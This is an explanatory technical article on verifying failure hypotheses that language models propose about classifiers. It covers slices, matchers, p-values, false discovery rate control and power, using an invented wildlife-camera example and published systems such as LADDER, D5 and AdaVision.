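# Testing Failure Hypotheses Proposed by a Language Model: Procedure and Statistics

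## What the loop does and why its findings need testing

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually measure its quality by the share of test inputs it labels wrongly, but this single figure can hide large differences between groups of inputs. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Its log loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse, was 0.35 over all 30,000 records. It was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men, and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

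Finding such groups by hand is slow because nobody knows in advance which conditions to look at, and most image collections have no labels for weather, time of day or background. Researchers therefore use language models for part of the search. The language model reads a description of the task, or of the inputs the classifier got wrong, and writes in plain words the conditions under which the classifier might fail. The rest of the system then tests the classifier on examples that meet each condition.

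A wrong suggestion can do harm if no one catches it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that believes its detector misses stop signs in snow, when it does just as well in snow as anywhere else. The company may pay for extra field tests in snowy regions or hold back the product there. Trying to fix the imagined fault can also make the detector worse on other groups of images.

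### The loop and its parts

In an invented example, a conservation group uses a classifier to decide whether each photo from its motion-triggered forest cameras shows a fox. The classifier, which is the one under test, is wrong on 10% of photos. It misses some foxes and labels some dogs and empty clearings as foxes.

A failure hypothesis is a statement in words that the classifier errs more often on inputs that meet a stated condition, such as "it errs more on snow". The slice is the set of photos that meet the condition, here all photos with snow. The proposer is the language model that writes the hypotheses. In the example, it writes 20, including ones about snow, night, rain on the lens, and animals half hidden by grass.

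The next part is the verifier, which gathers examples for a hypothesis, runs the classifier on them and decides whether the hypothesis stands. It can search an archive for snow photos or have an image generator make some. A model or a person, called the matcher, judges whether each candidate photo really shows snow. The classifier then labels the photos, and the verifier compares those labels with the correct ones. If the error rate is 18% on snow photos and 10% in the comparison set (the photos without snow), the error-rate difference, which some papers call the "lift", is 8 percentage points. The verifier decides whether 8 points is enough evidence and returns the result to the proposer. The proposer may then drop snow, narrow it to "snow at night", or move on to something else, and the loop repeats.

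Published systems divide the work in much this way. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system built at Apple for object detectors, a language model writes hypotheses such as "bicycle at night". A second model, which handles both images and text, acts as the matcher. It receives the hypothesis and an image with a marked region, and its relative preference for "yes" over "no" becomes a matching score between 0 and 1.

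*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of results returning to the proposer. Its agent looks for features that raise a vision model's score for an object, a slightly different target from features that raise the error rate. The agent guesses a feature, generates or edits images to test the guess, and draws a conclusion. A separate language model then writes prompts for two new sets of images, with and without the feature. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, the agent revises its conclusion and repeats the process. In one run it first proposed that a model recognised teddy bears by "educational settings", then moved on to children playing with the bear. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds, and the limit was ten. The benchmark results suggest that repeating the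 process improves the explanations, but every extra round also gives a wrong explanation another chance to pass the threshold by luck.

The method has several precursors. Slice Finder (Chung and colleagues, 2018) searched tables for slices defined by column values, such as country = DE and gender = male, so it could find only conditions that already had a column. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) removed that limit for text. GPT-3 read a few samples from each of two collections and proposed ways in which the collections differ, and a second model, the verifier, checked the proposals on more samples. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a language model wrote test inputs and a person kept the valid ones. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues,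 2022) applied interactive testing to images. Later systems, including *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) and the two from 2025 described above, write hypotheses about a vision model's errors. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a statistical guarantee for this kind of loop, but tests the procedure on generative models, not on classifiers.

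### A failing photo and a failure pattern

Suppose the proposer has seen one photo of a fox in snow that the classifier labelled "no fox". This failing example is almost no evidence about whether snow makes errors more likely. A classifier that errs on 10% of photos whatever the weather has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of misreading at least one in a batch of 20 snow photos.

Gao and colleagues use the terms "test" and "bug" for this distinction. A test is one image with an expected output, and it can fail. A bug is a topic, such as stop signs in snow, whose failure rate is far above the baseline. Madras and colleagues make the same distinction between failure cases and failure modes.

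Collecting more failing examples doesn't show whether a model fails more often under some condition, because calculating an error rate requires counting the successes too. If 60% of the forest photos were taken at night, about 60% of the misread photos will be night photos even when darkness has no effect on errors. A proposer that reads only the errors will see mostly night photos and could reasonably write "it errs more at night".

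Johnson and colleagues measured how often such readings are wrong when people make them. Fifteen participants with some training in machine learning looked at grids of 20 images on which an object detector did badly, and wrote 180 hypotheses about where it fails. The researchers then searched for images that fitted each hypothesis, and found at least 15 for 136 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the object class overall. Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for grids of randomly selected errors, and 49% and 73% for grids made by two algorithms that grouped errors by visual similarity.

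Surprisingly, hypotheses that fitted most of the images in their grid were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses drawn from the algorithms' grids. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms, which they describe as built to return subsets with many errors, select the failures within a group and leave out its successes. A grid could then contain only giraffes behind trees, most of them missed by the detector, even though the detector finds most giraffes behind trees.

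The 51% figure is rough. Each hypothesis was tested on 15 to 40 images, so some verdicts must be due to chance, and a hypothesis that missed the 20-point mark may still describe a real gap of 10 points. A language model might also do better or worse than computer science students. But the weakness lies in the evidence they were shown, so a language model that reads the same grid faces it too.

### Twenty hypotheses and the false discoveries among them

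To test the hypothesis "it errs more on snow", the verifier starts with the null hypothesis that the classifier's error rate on snow photos is no higher than the stated baseline, here 10%. The verifier gathers 100 snow photos at random, and the classifier gets 18 wrong. If its true error rate on snow were exactly 10%, the number of errors in 100 photos would follow a binomial distribution, and the probability of 18 or more would be 0.010. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A tester who had set a threshold of 0.05 beforehand would confirm the hypothesis, and would do so for any count of 16 or more errors in 100 photos.

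*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to common misreadings of p-values. The most harmful misreading in an audit is to take 0.010 as the probability that snow makes no difference. The p-value was calculated by assuming that snow makes no difference, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true. That probability depends on how many of the proposer's ideas are correct in the first place.

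In the worst case, all 20 ideas are wrong and all 20 null hypotheses are true. A false discovery is a confirmed hypothesis whose null hypothesis is true. Each test at 0.05 has a 5% chance of producing one, so the audit produces 20 × 0.05 = 1 on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false discoveries is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There is therefore about a 64% chance that the conservation group will receive a report of at least one confirmed failure, even though the classifier has none of the 20 faults. Chung and colleagues do the same calculation for eight tests and get 34%.

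Real audits differ slightly from this arithmetic. Because errors come in whole numbers, the probability of 16 or more in 100 under the null hypothesis is 4.0%, not 5%, which lowers the average number of false discoveries to 0.8 and the chance of at least one from 64% to 56%. Hypotheses also overlap, since "snow", "white background" and "winter" pick out many of the same photos. Overlap leaves the average number of false discoveries unchanged but makes them more likely to occur together. True findings also tend to occur together. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) reports an audit of a language model on questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. The procedure confirmed six patterns, five of which were versions of the same difficulty with long chains of lookups.

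False discoveries are usually limited by controlling one of two rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of false discoveries among all reported hypotheses, counted as zero when nothing is reported. If all 20 null hypotheses are true, the two rates are equal because every report is false. The FDR is lower when some of the reported hypotheses are correct. Suppose four of the 20 conditions double the error rate to 20%, the other 16 have no effect, and each condition is tested on its own 100 photos and reported if there are at least 16 errors. The family-wise error rate is then about 48% and the FDR about 13%. A group willing to investigate one false report among several real faults may accept this FDR, but the family-wise error rate matters more if a single false report would halt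 a deployment.

Loops that skip the statistics can do far worse. Madras and colleagues estimated FDRs between about 0.4 and 0.95 for methods in which a language model judged for itself which patterns it had found, again in generative models. A numerical rule helps only if it accounts for chance. By default, Zhang and colleagues keep a hypothesis if errors rise steeply enough with the matching score. They measure this slope in the steepest of many small windows, which may hold as few as five image regions, so noise alone can produce a slope that passes a fixed threshold. They also tried a rank-correlation test with a p-value threshold, which at least accounts for chance within each test.

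Selection also makes the selected differences look larger than they are. The largest of 20 measured differences is usually large partly because of luck, a problem Repantis and colleagues call "measurement under selection". Among the five patterns of higher error that they confirmed, the three largest differences fell from 67, 55 and 44 points at the selection stage to 48, 42 and 34 on examples held back for checking, while the other two grew. The five patterns overlap too much to count as separate evidence, but the largest selected measurements do tend to shrink in this way.

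Stricter thresholds reduce false discoveries, but they also reduce power, the probability that a test confirms a real failure of a given size. If the true error rate on snow is 20%, a test with 100 photos and a threshold of 0.05 confirms the failure 87% of the time. Power falls to 37% with 20 photos, and to 43% with 100 photos if the true error rate is 15%. Few photos exist of rare conditions, so a proposer's correct hypotheses about them will often go unconfirmed.

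Repantis and colleagues simulated their own procedure to see what it would miss. With 160 examples, half for selection and half for checking, and ten candidate conditions, it confirmed a real 15-point difference in under 9% of runs. It reached 80% only when the difference was 36 or 37 points. The procedure confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks, but at that level of power, this result would be expected even if the model had several moderate weaknesses.

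## Having a language model propose failure hypotheses

Testing each hypothesis requires photos, so a proposer that writes vague or repetitive hypotheses wastes much of an audit. The hypotheses depend largely on the proposer's input, which can be only a description of the task, a fixed list of sentences to choose from, captions of photos that the classifier got right and wrong, or the results of earlier tests.

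### What the proposer reads

A proposer that knows only the task will list conditions most people would think of. For the fox classifier, these might be night, snow, fog and distant animals. Because the proposer sees no photos, all of them stay available for testing, and accidental patterns in a few photos can't mislead it. It can also name conditions that the archive doesn't contain yet. But it will miss faults that come from quirks of the training data. Ghosh and colleagues built such a fault on purpose by pasting a yellow box and a red box onto bird photos. In 95% of the training images of one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one, and the classifier came to rely on that. A proposer told only that the model classifies birds would not guess this. Ghosh and colleagues criticise an earlier system, HiBug, for prompting a language model without any text from the data, which they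 say yields superficial keywords. They did not test this claim, since for slice discovery they compared their system with two clustering methods and not with HiBug.

With a fixed list, researchers know the number of hypotheses in advance and can compare several methods on the same list, but they can't find a failure that isn't on it. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, tried one list that mostly named the objects in a set of street scenes, such as "showing a bus". Its entries weren't detailed enough to describe the difficult images.

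Captions of right and wrong cases let the proposer pick up features that nobody thought to list, including relations between objects. LADDER, the system of Ghosh and colleagues, found the two boxes this way, but the test was favourable because the captions described the boxes and their positions. If a captioning model never mentions rain on the lens, the proposer cannot suggest it. The captions should also cover both right and wrong cases. In one variant of LADDER, the language model read descriptions of correctly classified images only, and features common to the whole class will fill such descriptions whether or not they affect errors. The variant did about as well as the standard version on ordinary photos but worse on chest X-rays, where the standard version could use real radiology reports.

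A proposer that sees the results of earlier tests can drop failed ideas and refine promising ones, as the agent of Li and colleagues did. But the photos from those tests then influence later hypotheses, so they are not fresh evidence for those hypotheses. The proposer may also spend many rounds proposing variations of snow and never propose rain.

### Ranking candidates on more data

Zhong and colleagues built their 2022 system to describe how two collections of text differ. For an audit, the collections could be the messages that a spam filter labelled wrongly and those it labelled correctly.

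The prompt contains five texts from each collection because GPT-3 could take only about 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-3 then completes a sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". The system cuts the answer off at the first comma or full stop because GPT-3 otherwise tends to make a separate claim about each group, and the verifier would have to check two claims at once.

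Five random texts may not show the difference. The researchers therefore trained another model to tell the two collections apart. They drew texts from the 5% it was most confident about, from the top 20%, and from all of them. With ten random draws at each level and two completions per draw, they got 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidate hypotheses.

The verifier then checks each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection. A question-answering model judges whether the text from the first collection fits the description better than the text from the second, then answers again with the two texts swapped. If V and V_swapped are the two answers, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score for a pair is ½(V − V_swapped + 1). A description that fits both collections equally well averages 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly averages 1. The system returns the five candidates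 with the highest averages.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. A smaller version of GPT-3, without the verifier, came close to the human description in 4 cases (7%). Adding the verifier, which checks candidates on more data, raised this to 17 with the same proposer. Fine-tuning the proposer on examples of good hypotheses raised it to 33 (61%), and the largest version of GPT-3 reached 41 (76%). But the procedure ranks candidates without a significance test, so it would return five descriptions even for two random halves of the same collection.

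*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced D5, a successor system that adds the user's goal to the prompt along with the samples. Three of the researchers rated hypotheses without knowing which prompt had produced them. They judged 79% directly relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't. A proposer's prompt therefore needs to include the purpose of the audit, even when it contains plenty of data.

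The second addition is a pair of significance tests. D5 splits each collection into an exploration half and a validation half. GPT-3 proposes 60 hypotheses from the exploration half, and a smaller language model judges which texts in that half fit each one. D5 then runs a t-test, which compares two averages, and discards every hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. It repeats this process for descriptions that fit the second collection better. Across 675 problems, 3,296 hypotheses remained.

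This filter reuses the data that suggested the hypotheses, and it relies on a model's judgement of what fits. The researchers therefore ran a second test on the validation half with human judges, but they could afford it for only 21 hypotheses. They picked these by hand, partly because they expected them to give small p-values with fewer than 200 texts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the false discovery rate, kept 13 of the 21 at a limit of 10%. This limit applies to the 21 and gives little information about the other 3,275, which had passed only the first filter. One of the 13 concerned the errors of two language-inference classifiers. An informal tone was more common in texts that only the first classifier got right than in texts that only the second got right.

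D5 scores a hypothesis by the share of texts that fit it in the first collection minus the share in the second. If the first collection holds the classifier's errors and the second its correct answers, this score is positive exactly when the error rate is higher inside the slice than outside. But its size also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the fox classifier errs on 10% of photos outside the slice. A condition that covers 5% of all photos and has an 18% error rate scores about 4 points, and so does a condition that covers 1% of photos and has a 50% error rate. Ranking by this score therefore favours common, mild failures over rare, severe ones. An auditor who cares about severity should use the difference in error rates.

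Zhong and colleagues also tried training a proposer on its own best-scoring hypotheses. The average score given by the language model rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but the score from human judges rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The experiment was small, with only four texts per group, but a proposer trained on a flawed verifier's scores may well learn to raise those scores without improving its hypotheses to match.

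### LADDER, from mean difference to slice

Ghosh and colleagues apply the idea to image classifiers. LADDER works on one class at a time, for example all photos that really show a fox:

1. It takes the classifier's internal features for each image and maps them into the embedding space of CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers so that an image lies close to sentences that describe it. For medical images it uses medical versions of CLIP.
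2. It averages the mapped features of the correctly classified images, does the same for the misclassified ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result points towards whatever the correct cases have and the errors lack.
3. From a collection of captions or radiology reports, it retrieves the sentences closest to this difference, 200 for ordinary photos and 100 for medical images.
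4. GPT-4o reads the sentences, but no images, and writes hypotheses that the classifier is "biased toward" some attribute. For each one it also writes five test sentences describing images that have the attribute.
5. LADDER averages the embeddings of the five sentences and measures how similar each image is to that average. The images whose similarity falls below a threshold form the slice.
6. The slice counts as an error slice if its error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%.

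The slice consists of images that lack the attribute. If the classifier recognises foxes best on green grass, GPT-4o will receive many sentences about grass and propose that the classifier is biased towards it. The slice will then contain fox photos taken on snow, sand, gravel, tarmac and other backgrounds without grass. Testing the effect of snow in particular requires a further hypothesis.

Some of the differences LADDER found are very large. On X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, the classifier was right about 98% of the time if a chest tube was present and 31% of the time if it wasn't. Doctors insert these tubes to treat the condition, so the classifier was partly detecting the treatment. A significance test is hardly necessary for a gap that large unless the groups are tiny.

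Smaller gaps do need one, and Ghosh and colleagues report none. They ran their experiments with three random seeds, which indicates how much the results vary from run to run but not whether a slice could have passed the 10% rule by luck. The paper also doesn't say whether 10% means percentage points or a proportion of the class's error rate. For a class with a 10% error rate, the threshold would be 20% on the first reading and 11% on the second. A slice of 100 photos with no real problem would reach the 20% threshold about once in 500 tries, but it would reach the 11% threshold in 42% of tries. With only 20 photos, 13% of harmless slices would pass even the 20% threshold.

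A second weakness is that LADDER sorts images into slices using the features of the classifier under test. The test sentences usually name the class, as in "A dog running on the beach near the ocean". If the classifier represents a dog photo much as it represents cats, that photo may score low on every sentence about dogs, whatever its background. Low-similarity slices could then contain more errors for almost any attribute. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on breast scans, where GPT-4o read patient records and the researchers formed slices from the recorded values. They found a 19.5-point accuracy gap between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. For photos, using a separate model to match images to sentences would also avoid the problem, though that model would make its own errors.

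The published hypotheses also need checking for errors. The list for the "horizontal bar" class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, includes "yellow flower" and "black ant". The accuracies are within one point of those listed for the "ant" class, which suggests a copying mistake.

### Scoring a ready-made list against a margin

Csurka and colleagues start from a list of sentences that a person or a language model wrote beforehand. Their system divides the images into easy and hard ones, usually by how confident the model under test is, so it can work without correct labels. It groups similar images within each set and pairs each hard group with the most similar easy group. It then looks for sentences that fit the hard group better than the easy one and keeps three per group.

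The researchers count a selected sentence as describing a failure if the model's average performance on the images that match the sentence is below its overall average by more than a set margin. Their default margin is 0.2 standard deviations of the performance on single images. For the fox classifier, which labels each photo either right or wrong and has an overall error rate of 10%, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The margin would then be 6 percentage points, so a condition would need an error rate above 16% to count as a failure.

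Like LADDER's 10% rule, this margin does not depend on how many images a sentence fits. In a slice of 20 photos, 4 errors would exceed it, and the chance of 4 or more with no real effect is again 13%. The margin does help separate sentences that describe difficult images from sentences that explain the difficulty. The researchers tested a model that labels every pixel of a street scene rather than classifying whole images. On one dataset, their methods often chose sentences about fog or rain. These correctly described the hard images, but the model's performance in fog and rain was not far enough below average to count as a failure.

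Comparing with easy images can also hide a real failure. On the same dataset, three of the four methods missed "taken at night", where performance was well below average, because the most similar easy groups also contained night images.

### Turning a vague sentence into a testable one

Suppose the proposer writes that the fox classifier "struggles with winter scenes". Two people could test this hypothesis on the same archive and reach opposite conclusions, because it leaves five things unspecified.

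| Part | What "struggles with winter scenes" leaves open | Choice for the fox classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Snow, bare trees, or any photo from December to February? | Snow lies on the ground in view |
| Population | Fox photos only, or every photo? From which cameras? | Every photo from the group's forest cameras |
| Comparison set | Summer photos, or everything without snow? | Photos from the same cameras with no snow on the ground |
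| Direction | More errors, different errors, or lower confidence? | A higher error rate |
| Smallest difference that matters | Would one percentage point count? | 5 percentage points |

The rewritten hypothesis is that, among all photos from the group's forest cameras, the classifier has a higher error rate on those with snow on the ground than on those without. The group adds that a difference of less than 5 points would not change what the group does.

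A matcher should be able to tell from the photo alone whether the condition holds. This is often not possible with "winter", because a December photo without snow may look just like one from October. It also helps to settle borderline cases in advance, for instance by specifying that a thin patch of snow counts but frost doesn't.

The verdict on a hypothesis can depend on the population and the comparison set, even when the condition and the model stay the same. Csurka and colleagues ran one street-scene model on three datasets. The condition "Taken in a foggy weather" passed the margin on two and failed on the third. The third dataset concentrates on bad weather and poor light, so the model's average score, which its score on foggy images had to fall below, was probably already low.

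A condition can also raise the error rate by changing the mix of cases. Suppose the fox classifier misses 25% of foxes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other photos. If a quarter of all photos show a fox, the overall error rate is 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. Now suppose foxes appear in 65% of snow photos, perhaps because other animals stay in their dens. The error rate on snow photos becomes 0.65 × 25% + 0.35 × 5% = 18%, even though the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same as before. The hypothesis is still true as written, and the group may still want to check its snow photos by hand. But if it wants to know whether snow makes foxes harder to detect, it should restrict the population to fox photos and count only missed foxes. LADDER similarly works within one class.

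Fixing the direction in advance stops the tester from counting every surprising result as a success. An error rate of 3% on snow would be interesting, but it would not confirm this hypothesis.

The group can use the smallest difference that matters, here 5 points, in two ways. It can keep the null hypothesis that the error rate on snow is no higher than 10%, and use the 5 points to decide how many photos to gather and whether a confirmed failure deserves a response. To detect a true rate of 15% with 80% power, it would need between 250 and 300 snow photos. Or it can add the 5 points to the null hypothesis and test whether the error rate is above 15%. The 18 errors in 100 photos would then have a p-value of 0.24, and confirming this stronger claim at the 0.05 threshold would take 22 errors. The fox example uses the first approach.

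### Duplicates, narrow conditions and restated errors

Proposers often return the same hypothesis in different words. For one set of airline reviews, D5 returned a hypothesis about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff. Csurka and colleagues used a list written by a language model, which contained "taken at night", "mesmerizing moonlight", "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight". Such variants use up test photos and take up places on the list that other failures could have filled. They also make the number of independent findings look larger than it is, which affects how the FDR should be interpreted.

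Comparing the wording catches only some duplicates. It's safer to run the matcher on a sample of photos and see which conditions select nearly the same photos. The group should merge such pairs, perhaps "snow" and "white background", before looking at any error rates, and keep the wording that a matcher can judge most reliably. If it merges them after the test, it will be tempted to keep whichever wording did better.

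Overly narrow conditions often arise when the proposer describes one example in detail, which Zhong and colleagues call "ranting". One of their hypotheses was that a text contains the word "turned", with an added explanation about the weather turning. An equivalent for a camera photo would be "a half-hidden fox in snow at night". If 5% of photos show snow, 60% are night photos and 10% show a half-hidden animal, and the three are unrelated, only 3 photos in 1,000 meet all three conditions, which will rarely be enough to test. The proposer should start with the broadest condition that makes sense, here "snow", and narrow it only if the broad version shows a difference or there is a specific reason to expect one.

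Some conditions only restate the error. Zhong and colleagues give the example of comparing high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style. The description "achieves higher scores" separates the two groups perfectly but doesn't describe their style. For the fox classifier, "photos in which the fox is hard to recognise" has the same fault if the matcher can see which photos the classifier missed. A matcher should therefore be able to apply the condition without knowing the classifier's output.

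The choice of population can create the same circularity. Among photos that the classifier labelled "fox", those that show only a dog have an error rate of 100% by definition. Csurka and colleagues found a similar case on ImageNet, where some of the hard images for "acoustic guitar" were electric guitars and banjos that the model had mistaken for acoustic ones. A useful hypothesis would have all dog photos as its slice and would be tested by measuring how often the classifier labels them "fox".

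### How many hypotheses to ask for

Writing hypotheses is cheap; Ghosh and colleagues paid $2.51 to have GPT-4o do it for all six of their datasets. Asking for more hypotheses also makes it more likely that the list includes a real failure. To measure how often D5 finds the right answer, Zhong and colleagues generated pairs of text collections with one known, relevant difference. A hypothesis picked at random from GPT-4's proposals matched that difference 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the one the verifier scored highest. Today's models would probably do better than GPT-4, but choosing among many candidates will probably still help.

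Testing hypotheses takes more resources than proposing them. Suppose the conservation group can obtain 2,000 test photos. If it tests 20 hypotheses on 100 photos each, and four of the conditions double the error rate as in the earlier example, it can expect to confirm 3.5 of those four and make 0.6 false discoveries. If it spreads the same photos over 100 hypotheses, each gets 20, and power falls from 87% to 37%. The longer list would need to contain nine or ten real failures for the group to confirm as many, and the group would also make about four false discoveries.

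The group can get some of the benefit of a long list by asking for about 60 hypotheses, merging the duplicates, and screening what remains on its discovery set. It would then properly test only the 20 most promising, using photos the proposer has not seen. The screening can be rough, but if it uses very few photos, it will discard real failures too.

The group should write down the final wording of the shortlisted hypotheses before gathering the test photos. If the test doesn't support "snow on the ground" and someone changes it to "deep snow" after looking at the errors, "deep snow" is a new hypothesis and needs new photos.

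## Gathering retrieved examples

The conservation group has a shortlist of 20 hypotheses and wants about 100 test photos for each. For the snow hypothesis, the matcher must determine whether each photo shows snow on the ground. To count errors, the verifier also needs a correct label for whether the photo shows a fox. Mistakes about the snow or the fox can shrink a real difference in error rates or create a false one, as can the choice of where and how to search.

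### Finding photos that meet the condition

The easiest method is to use metadata, the information stored with each photo. The time and date separate night photos from day photos almost perfectly, but they are little help in finding photos with snow and no help in finding photos with rain on the lens.

For conditions without metadata, the group can use CLIP to rank the archive by similarity to a phrase such as "snow on the ground" and keep the photos above a threshold. LADDER also uses a similarity threshold, but keeps the images below it. A high threshold selects only the most obvious snow scenes, while a low one also keeps photos of pale sand and fog. Gao and colleagues warn that CLIP's retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex, and that it probably works less well on specialised material such as satellite images.

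Johnson and colleagues measured how often this kind of search returns images that don't match the description. For five hypotheses, including "a photo of a giraffe with zebras", they looked at the 80 most similar images and found that only 48% matched. They suspected that the word "giraffe" made the search favor very typical giraffes, with or without zebras. When they ranked images by how much better they fitted the full description than "a photo of a giraffe", the share that matched rose to 75%.

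A third method is to ask a model a yes-or-no question about each photo. GH-ESD, the system of Zhang and colleagues, works this way. It calculates its matching score from the raw scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word:

matching score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

If "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 0.6, the matching score is 0.80. This method can handle relations such as "a bicycle partially occluded by a person", but it needs a separate answer for each pair of photo and condition, so checking 2,000 photos against 20 conditions takes 40,000 answers.

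People can also do the matching themselves if they have clear rules. Johnson and colleagues wrote a labelling guide. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photo had to contain at least one person and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They checked the rules against the photos that the hypothesis's author had marked as fitting. They did not know the model's error rate on the photos while matching, so it could not influence their decisions.

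It often makes sense to have a model pick photos and a person check them. If 5% of archive photos show snow, a person would have to check about 2,000 random photos to find 100 that do. If 70% of the model's picks really show snow, the person needs to check only about 143 picks. Checking removes the photos the model wrongly accepted, but not the bias from snow photos the model missed.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the human work further by training a small matcher on a few human decisions about which online comments belonged to a slice. The matcher then selected the comments with the least certain predictions for labelling next. On several slices, training on 2–10% of the available membership labels gave accuracy comparable to training on all of them. For one slice, based on the reader reaction "disagree", the best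 result was 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels.

The method may save less labelling in other audits. The data were comments from a toxicity dataset, not photos, and in one set-up the "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Accuracy can also overstate how well a matcher works when the slice is rare. If 5% of photos show snow, a matcher that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. Because the method selects difficult cases for labelling, those cases are not a random sample from which to estimate the classifier's error rate.

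### Who supplies the correct class label

Photos that already have labels are the best place to start. Johnson and colleagues used COCO, a public collection in which people had labelled the objects, so they only had to judge whether each photo matched the hypothesis. They checked 180 hypotheses with at most 80 photos each, which required at most 14,400 judgements.

If the fox archive has no labels, someone has to look at each test photo. At 15 seconds each, 2,000 photos take a little over eight hours. More detailed labels take far longer. Annotators spent 1,500 person-hours on a collection of about 12,000 images for the benchmark that accompanies GH-ESD. They matched the errors of several models to 42 hypotheses written by experts, and corrected the boxes and outlines around objects.

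Using another model to label the foxes is cheaper but risky, because the condition may affect that model too. Suppose the labelling model is wrong on 8% of snow photos and 2% of the others, and the fox classifier is wrong on 10% of both. If their mistakes are unrelated, the classifier will appear to err on 16.4% of snow photos and 11.6% of the rest. The labelling model's errors alone create this difference of almost 5 points. A person should therefore check at least a sample of its labels, both inside and outside the slice, without seeing the classifier's answer.

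### AdaVision

AdaVision, a system by Gao and colleagues, combines web retrieval with human labelling. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP fetches the nearest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned web images. The system runs the model under test on these images, and the user marks some results as passed, failed or off-topic. These marks supply both the class judgement and the matching judgement.

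The next search uses the topic's name and up to three images the user has already marked, with a preference for failures. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks then rank likely failures first and likely off-topic images last. Each round therefore moves towards images that the model gets wrong. When a topic is exhausted, GPT-3 suggests new ones, based on prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of {LABEL}" and earlier topics with high failure rates. The user decides which suggestions to follow.

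Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field looked for failures in image classification, object detection or captioning models. Each completed one round of 15 to 20 minutes with the full AdaVision system and another with plain CLIP search. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. A topic counted as a bug once it had 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task. Of the 40 users, 28 found at least one bug with AdaVision, compared with 16 with plain search. One of the bugs was that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

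The passes and failures from an AdaVision session can't be used to calculate a topic's failure rate, because AdaVision searches for failures. Even a topic with a 5% failure rate can yield ten failures if the user looks at enough images. Gao and colleagues ran a separate check on 30 topics from six ImageNet categories. For each topic, they searched using only its name, left out images that users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that fitted the topic.

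ViT-H/14, a strong image classifier at the time, failed on 28.5% of these images on average. Its failure rate was 1.3% for generic searches such as "a photo of a banana". For topics from Domino, an algorithm that clusters a model's errors and captions the clusters, its failure rate was 7% to 9%, even after the researchers removed nonsensical captions. These rates are from 2022 and are weak evidence about current classifiers.

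### Systems that add a statistical test

Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, describe ASICS, which searches existing text inputs for categories on which a model does well or badly. They tested it on language models, not on classifiers, but its steps would suit either:

1. **Propose.** A language model reads batches of inputs and writes descriptions of categories.
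2. **Falsify.** A language model tries to apply each description to 20 random inputs. If it can't decide with confidence for two or more of them, ASICS drops the category as too vague. This step tests whether the wording is clear, not whether the hypothesis is true.
3. **Score.** A language model decides which inputs belong to each remaining category, and ASICS calculates the average performance on them.

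On 1,000 user prompts, the proposer wrote 128 categories and the falsifier left 67. Removing near-duplicates and categories close to the average left seven.

Sobhani and colleagues compared two chatbots, LLaMA 3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, selecting categories on 30% of the prompts and evaluating them on the other 70%. They tested five categories and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. Only one category, requests to make writing more professional, met this threshold. People preferred LLaMA's answer for 35% of these requests, compared with 52% overall. Counting five tests is reasonable because the evaluation prompts played no part in choosing the categories. If the researchers had selected and tested categories on the same prompts, they would have needed to account for all the candidates they discarded.

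GH-ESD instead tests whether errors become more common as the matching score rises, using only image regions with a score above 0.5. In the default version, the line fitted to the steepest window must have a slope above 0.2. Chance can easily produce such a slope in a small window. For example, if a window contains five regions with scores of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95, and the model gets only the last one wrong, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold.

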